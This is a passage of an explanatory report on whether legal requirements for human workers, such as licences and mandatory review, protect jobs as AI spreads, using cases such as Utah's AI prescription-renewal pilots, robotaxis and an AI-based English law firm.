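One reason is that doctors order more scans, especially for ageing patients. Another is that radiologists do much more than read images. A study of Canadian hospitals found that they spent about 36 percent of their time on interpretation and the rest on tasks such as procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI halved the time spent on interpretation, it would save 18 percent of their work, and a 22 percent increase in total work would keep them all busy. A third reason is that most of the software has looked for only one or a few conditions at a time.

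The growth of radiology is weak evidence that legal requirements protect jobs. Radiologists would probably have kept most of their work over this period without any law, because hospitals still needed them. If AI can interpret every kind of scan as well as radiologists can, the law will matter more, and the number of jobs will depend largely on how long a doctor has to spend on each report.

### Signing without reviewing

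A requirement that a human make a decision protects little work if the human can approve a machine's decision without considering it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of a doctor's time, whereas at ten minutes each they would take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 30 doctors.

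In the invented economy, the same change could cut the reserved share of hours from 15 percent to well under 1 percent, and the three remaining jobs to almost none. The law would still require a licensed person, whose name would still appear on each decision.

Professionals have a reason to be more careful when they are liable for mistakes, as a doctor is who signs a wrong report. But even a doctor who looks at the image may rely too much on AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

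A legislature that wanted people to keep doing the work, rather than only signing off on it, could limit how many cases one person may approve in a day, as the laboratory rule does. It could also require reviewers to reach a decision before seeing the machine's. Both measures would make the service more expensive, and neither is common in laws about AI.

### Customers who do without a professional

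Most licensing laws restrict only what people do for others, so customers can also use AI themselves, for example to draft a will. If half of the customers in the invented economy did this, the reserved tasks would support one and a half jobs instead of three, without anyone breaking or changing the law.

Customers can most easily use AI instead of a professional when they need only advice or a document. It is harder when a professional controls access to something else they need. A chatbot may correctly identify an infection, but a pharmacy won't hand over an antibiotic without a prescription, and a hospital won't usually run a CT scan without a doctor's order. Free advice can also bring professionals more work, for example when a chatbot tells someone that her headaches need a scan.

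New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol is unusual because it stops customers from doing the work themselves. Similar bans on using AI for one's own legal or medical questions would protect many more jobs than licences do. But they would be very hard to enforce, and most people would probably resent them more than they resent waiting for an attendant.

### Professional control in law firms

Lawyers have unusually strong control over their own work, so law firms offer some evidence of how a profession responds to new technology. Sako, Qian and Attolini (2022), in *Future of professional work*, studied online job adverts from 2014 to 2020, including about 890,000 from the British legal sector and 790,000 from the American one. They expected firms to give digital work to lawyers or to paralegals under them if lawyers' control was tight, and to give more of it to others, such as data scientists,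 if that control was looser.

Traditional law firms in Britain belong only to lawyers, but since a 2007 reform, firms in England and Wales can also have owners from other professions. Traditional firms asked for digital skills more often than firms with mixed ownership in adverts for paralegals and similar staff, by 1.4 percentage points, but there was no significant difference in adverts for lawyers. In the United States, where lawyers may not share ownership of a firm with other professions, employers asked for digital skills more often than in Britain, by 1.2 points in adverts for lawyers and 1.5 points in adverts for other legal staff.

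These results partly fit the theory, but the published estimates for staff outside the legal professions do not. They show more demand for these workers' digital skills at traditional firms and in the United States, where the theory predicts less. A simpler explanation for the American results is that firms there used more technology in every kind of job. Either way, tight professional control did not keep technology out of law firms and at most influenced who worked with it.

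Sako and colleagues counted job adverts rather than jobs lost or saved, but their comparison shows how much the reserved work can vary within one profession. American states forbid unlicensed people to practise any kind of law, while British solicitors have exclusive rights only over certain activities, such as speaking for clients in court. Yet the legal sector accounted for a larger share of online job adverts in Britain (1.65 percent) than in the United States (0.42 percent). Differences in how firms advertise may explain much of that gap, but it is not evidence that lawyers need a broad legal monopoly to find work.

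## Whether legal requirements for humans will last

A rule that requires a human worker protects jobs only while it stays in force. Oregon kept its ban on self-service petrol for 72 years, and the union agreement that put firemen on diesel locomotives lasted 26 years. AI may create more pressure to end such rules than card-operated pumps or diesel engines did, because it could make them expensive to keep in many professions at once.

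### Why the rules might last

In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (2022), Carollo, Hicks and colleagues model a politician who wants as much active support as possible from practitioners and their customers. In the model, people tend to become active only if a law affects them enough to make campaigning or complaining worthwhile.

Suppose a licensing law raises the income of 1,000 practitioners by $5,000 a year each and costs a million customers $10 a year each. Customers lose $10 million a year, twice what the practitioners gain. But if becoming politically active costs $200 in time and money, only the practitioners will do it, and politicians will hear only from people who want the law.

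Carollo and colleagues compared the model with state licensing laws for 238 occupations between 1870 and 2020. After an occupation formed a state professional association, the probability that the state would regulate it rose by about 15 percentage points within five years. The associations may not have caused the whole increase, because some may have formed when their members already expected a law. States also tended to license an occupation earlier if bad work could harm the public, which suggests that the laws do not serve only practitioners' interests.

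Once a profession is licensed, its own members usually control the licensing. Allensworth told Marketplace that licensing boards consist mostly of practitioners, who are experts in their field but not in the effects of regulation. She thinks this makes the boards slow to accept new technology.

Voters may also want to keep laws that require a human to do certain jobs. Edward Timmons and Clay Routledge of the Archbridge Institute, who favour less licensing, cite Reuters/Ipsos polls in which 71 percent of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 61 percent wanted the government to regulate AI for economic stability. But these answers don't measure how much more people would pay for a human lawyer or pharmacist.

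Courts are unlikely to remove legal requirements for humans. In the Arkansas train-crew case and the North Carolina drone case, judges largely left the decision to legislators.

Another reason to require a human is that someone has to be liable for mistakes. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for the harm it does. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether a company whose AI renews prescriptions has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Until they do, requiring a human signature is a simple way to make someone liable. This reason would weaken if courts held companies liable and insurers covered them.

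### Why the rules might erode

In the same model, a licence could lose its political support if AI could do the practitioners' work for almost nothing. The law might then cost each customer $300 a year instead of $10. Becoming politically active costs $200, so a million customers would now have a reason to complain. The practitioners would fight harder too, since they could lose their whole income, but there would still be only 1,000 of them. They would also face AI companies, which have far more money than a drone operator or a small start-up.

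People who cannot get a service have the strongest reason to object to laws that reserve it for human workers. The AI company Doctronic cited poor access to care when it asked Utah for permission to renew prescriptions. According to its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Utah had already tried to relieve the shortage by letting more nurse practitioners, pharmacists and other professionals prescribe.

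A sudden increase in demand can also force a change. Allensworth told Marketplace that medical boards had resisted telemedicine for years but relented during the pandemic.

Places that permit AI could also undercut those that forbid it, though less easily in licensed services than in manufacturing. A doctor who treats a patient by video generally needs a licence in the patient's state, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic covers only Utah residents, so a clinic in Nevada loses no patients to it. States may still copy each other. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

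### How often states repeal licences

States rarely repeal licensing laws. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons reported finding only eight cases in forty years of a state ending licensing for an occupation. States later reversed some of those repeals. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and began again in 2013. Colorado dropped its licence for funeral directors in 1983, but voted in 2024 to bring it back after scandals over mishandled bodies. More recently, Tennessee stopped licensing alarm installers, whose board had once blocked a face-recognition start-up.

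If each state licensed about 100 occupations, there would be 5,000 licensing laws. Eight repeals in forty years would then mean that an average of one law in 25,000 was repealed each year. This history is a poor guide to what happens when machines can do licensed work, because no machine could then do the work of most of these occupations.

Counting repeals also misses licences that remain in force but protect less work. A legislature can let other professions share the work, or an agency can stop enforcing the rule. Regulators can also narrow the definition of the reserved activity. Allensworth expects this to happen in law, with AI allowed to provide many services that now count as practising law. *Automating Licensed Professions* (Workman, 2026) reports that Tennessee's Supreme Court has asked for public comments on reforming legal regulation, although its request did not mention AI.

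### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend state rules for one company's product for up to 12 months at a time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the office signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, after earlier agreements for a teenage mental health app and for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

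Doctronic's AI system opened to patients in January 2026. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it is allowed to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. A licensed professional must have prescribed the drug first, and the AI is not allowed to change the dose or renew a controlled substance.

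The agreement left the licensing law unchanged, but the state's licensing division promised to "forgo any enforcement action" for unlicensed practice when the AI authorizes a renewal. It made a similar promise to doctors who let Doctronic put their names on renewals without dealing with the patient themselves. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription still carries the name of a licensed physician, pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor, and patients can sue for malpractice. A clinician therefore remains responsible for each renewal, even though Utah no longer requires one to review it.

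Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The company's AI gave the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81 percent of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2 percent. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription.

In September 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues *initial* prescriptions for acne. Both pilots reduce human review in stages. The table is based on published descriptions of both, including ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

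| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor reviews every renewal, until 250 in each group of drugs | A doctor approves every prescription, for 100 patients |
| 2 | The AI sends renewals itself, and doctors check 10 percent | The AI prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and a doctor reviews the cases daily |
| 3 | Doctors check a random sample | A doctor reviews a sample weekly |

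(The state's own description of such pilots differs slightly. It requires two doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage and allows less frequent reviews later.)

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and neither doctor would approve about 22 of them. If doctors checked only 10 percent, as in the second stage, they would see about two of those 22. Most of the 22 might be harmless, since a doctor who wants more information has not necessarily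 found a mistake. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it did not renew. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals, which would help those patients but might also let through more bad ones.

After three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

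Organized professions cannot always protect their licences, as Utah's pilot of AI medication refills shows. The doctors' licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a protest letter asking the state to suspend it immediately, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, had already said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time."

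But the state did set up a working group with the board and tighten the terms, removing two drugs and requiring each group of drugs to pass its own test of 250 prescriptions, rather than 250 in total. Slides from the State of Utah also list outside checks of the company's data. The board's protest probably contributed to these changes. In early July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal, according to ABC News, though the company expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and extending it required a new decision by the office.

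The range of permitted tasks has widened quickly. A second pilot for renewing prescriptions, run by Legion Health, covers only psychiatric drugs that are not controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla's system then went beyond renewing doctors' prescriptions to diagnosing and treating new patients, but only adults with non-severe acne, and only with creams and similar treatments. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations.

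Mello had warned that a company might also change a system substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget. Nolla's pilot is a different kind of expansion because it needed a separate agreement and review.

If these pilots succeed, they will reduce the work reserved for doctors without abolishing the medical licence. Oskowitz imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients, and the doctor's name would still be on every prescription.

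### Federal limits on AI prescribing

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that federal law might treat Nolla's system as a medical device that needs approval, and might allow only licensed humans to prescribe. Doctronic would not tell reporters whether it had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilots therefore depend on the agency's current policy, which a later administration could reverse.

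The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorized the system and the state permitted it. Workman points out that one system could then do the prescribing work of many people, and that the bill does not specify who is liable for mistakes. A similar bill from 2023 died without a vote. Federal law still limited prescribing to licensed professionals in July 2026, according to ABC News. The current bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027.

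### Driverless vehicles

California lets some taxis operate without a driver. In August 2023 its Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let two companies, Waymo and Cruise, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The state relied largely on the companies' own testing records and safety plans, and it overruled city officials who complained that the cars had blocked fire engines. The companies must still have remote staff in contact with the cars, and the state can withdraw their permits. It suspended Cruise's permits less than three months later, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

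Better evidence came after the decision, when Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and reported in 2025 that their cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury. The company has an interest in that result, but over so many miles it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Unions have tried to keep drivers in larger vehicles. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. Opponents of driverless cars did better in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. The technology was the same in both states, so politics probably explains much of the difference.

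Companies sometimes keep a person on the job even when the law does not require one. Texas allows trucks to run with nobody on board, and the company Aurora began running trucks this way in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one.

### An AI-based law firm in England

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. Its system can write a payment reminder for as little as £2 and guide a client through the small claims court.

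The regulator still applies every requirement for a human to what press reports described as the first AI law firm. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must have insurance. The client must approve each step, and the system may not suggest case law, where invented citations are a particular risk. The regulator based its decision on the firm's plans for checking quality and protecting confidential information, not on a trial comparing the system with solicitors.

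Garfield.Law therefore shows that a legal requirement for a human may need to change only slightly for AI to do most of the work. The firm charges £2 a letter, so a solicitor cannot spend long on each one. The firm may not have displaced many lawyers so far, since few businesses would pay a solicitor's usual fee to chase a debt of a few hundred pounds.

### Pilots and train crews

Attempts to reduce crews on planes and trains have been less successful. European regulators considered letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, which would allow airlines to carry fewer pilots on long flights. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that, in today's cockpits, this could not be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The agency kept the existing rule and turned to research on more automated cockpits. Pilots' unions had campaigned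 against the change, but the study also identified technical problems, such as how to tell whether a lone pilot has fallen asleep or become ill.

American policy on train crews has changed with the party in power. In 2019, under President Trump, the Federal Railroad Administration dropped a proposal to require two people on most trains, finding too little evidence that a second person made them safer, and tried to stop states from requiring two. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, and under President Biden the agency adopted the two-person rule in 2024. Trains had not become harder to automate in those five years, so such a rule can depend more on who is in government than on the technology.

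### Federal power over state AI laws

The federal government could also override state laws that require a human. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. But a president cannot repeal a state law, so these requirements stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

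Even a federal ban on state AI laws might affect few of the laws that require a human to do the work. It would threaten those that mention AI, such as the Illinois therapy law and the new rules on insurance refusals. But the 2025 proposal exempted laws that apply generally, and most licensing laws do not mention AI. A state that could no longer regulate AI therapists specifically could still prosecute anyone who practises therapy without a licence.

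Narrower bills could do more to remove legal requirements for humans. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in 2025, would override state laws requiring a human driver in fully automated trucks that cross state lines, according to Workman.

### Who pays for reserved work

Requiring a human raises prices for customers. A 2015 White House report on licensing found that stricter rules had raised prices in most of the studies it reviewed, by 3 to 16 percent. Those studies compared prices among human workers, and the difference between human and AI prices could be much larger. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor. If an AI prescription renewal cost $4 (an assumed price), a patient without a regular doctor who needed four renewals a year would pay $16 instead of $156. The extra cost is hardest on poor patients, which was also Etzioni's worry about reserving care work for people.

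Licences also keep out workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere, since few could spend years qualifying as, say, a surveyor. If AI displaced many office workers at once, such rules would push them towards unlicensed jobs and lower the pay there. A study cited by the R Street Institute found that looser licensing can offset more than 90 percent of the harm automation does to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. That study concerned robots, and places with fewer licences may differ in other ways that help workers.

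This argument assumes that people would do the work once the licence was gone. If AI could do it more cheaply, abolishing a surveyor's licence would open surveying to machines as well as to displaced office workers, who would gain little.

Defenders of reserved work reply that it delays job losses, as it did for long-serving firemen, and keeps someone accountable. But the delay helps only people who already have a protected job, unless governments use it to prepare everyone else.

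Accountability is a good reason to keep some legal requirements for humans, particularly while courts have not settled who pays for an AI system's mistakes. But those requirements may preserve few jobs. Utah, for example, requires malpractice insurance and a named doctor for each pilot program, and that doctor could be responsible for thousands of prescriptions.

A legislature could also require that a human do a job without requiring a qualification. New Jersey's petrol stations must employ attendants, for example, and almost anyone can become one. A similar rule for simple paperwork or companionship would reserve that work for people while leaving it open to displaced workers. Customers would still pay more, and the rule would suit only work that people can learn quickly.
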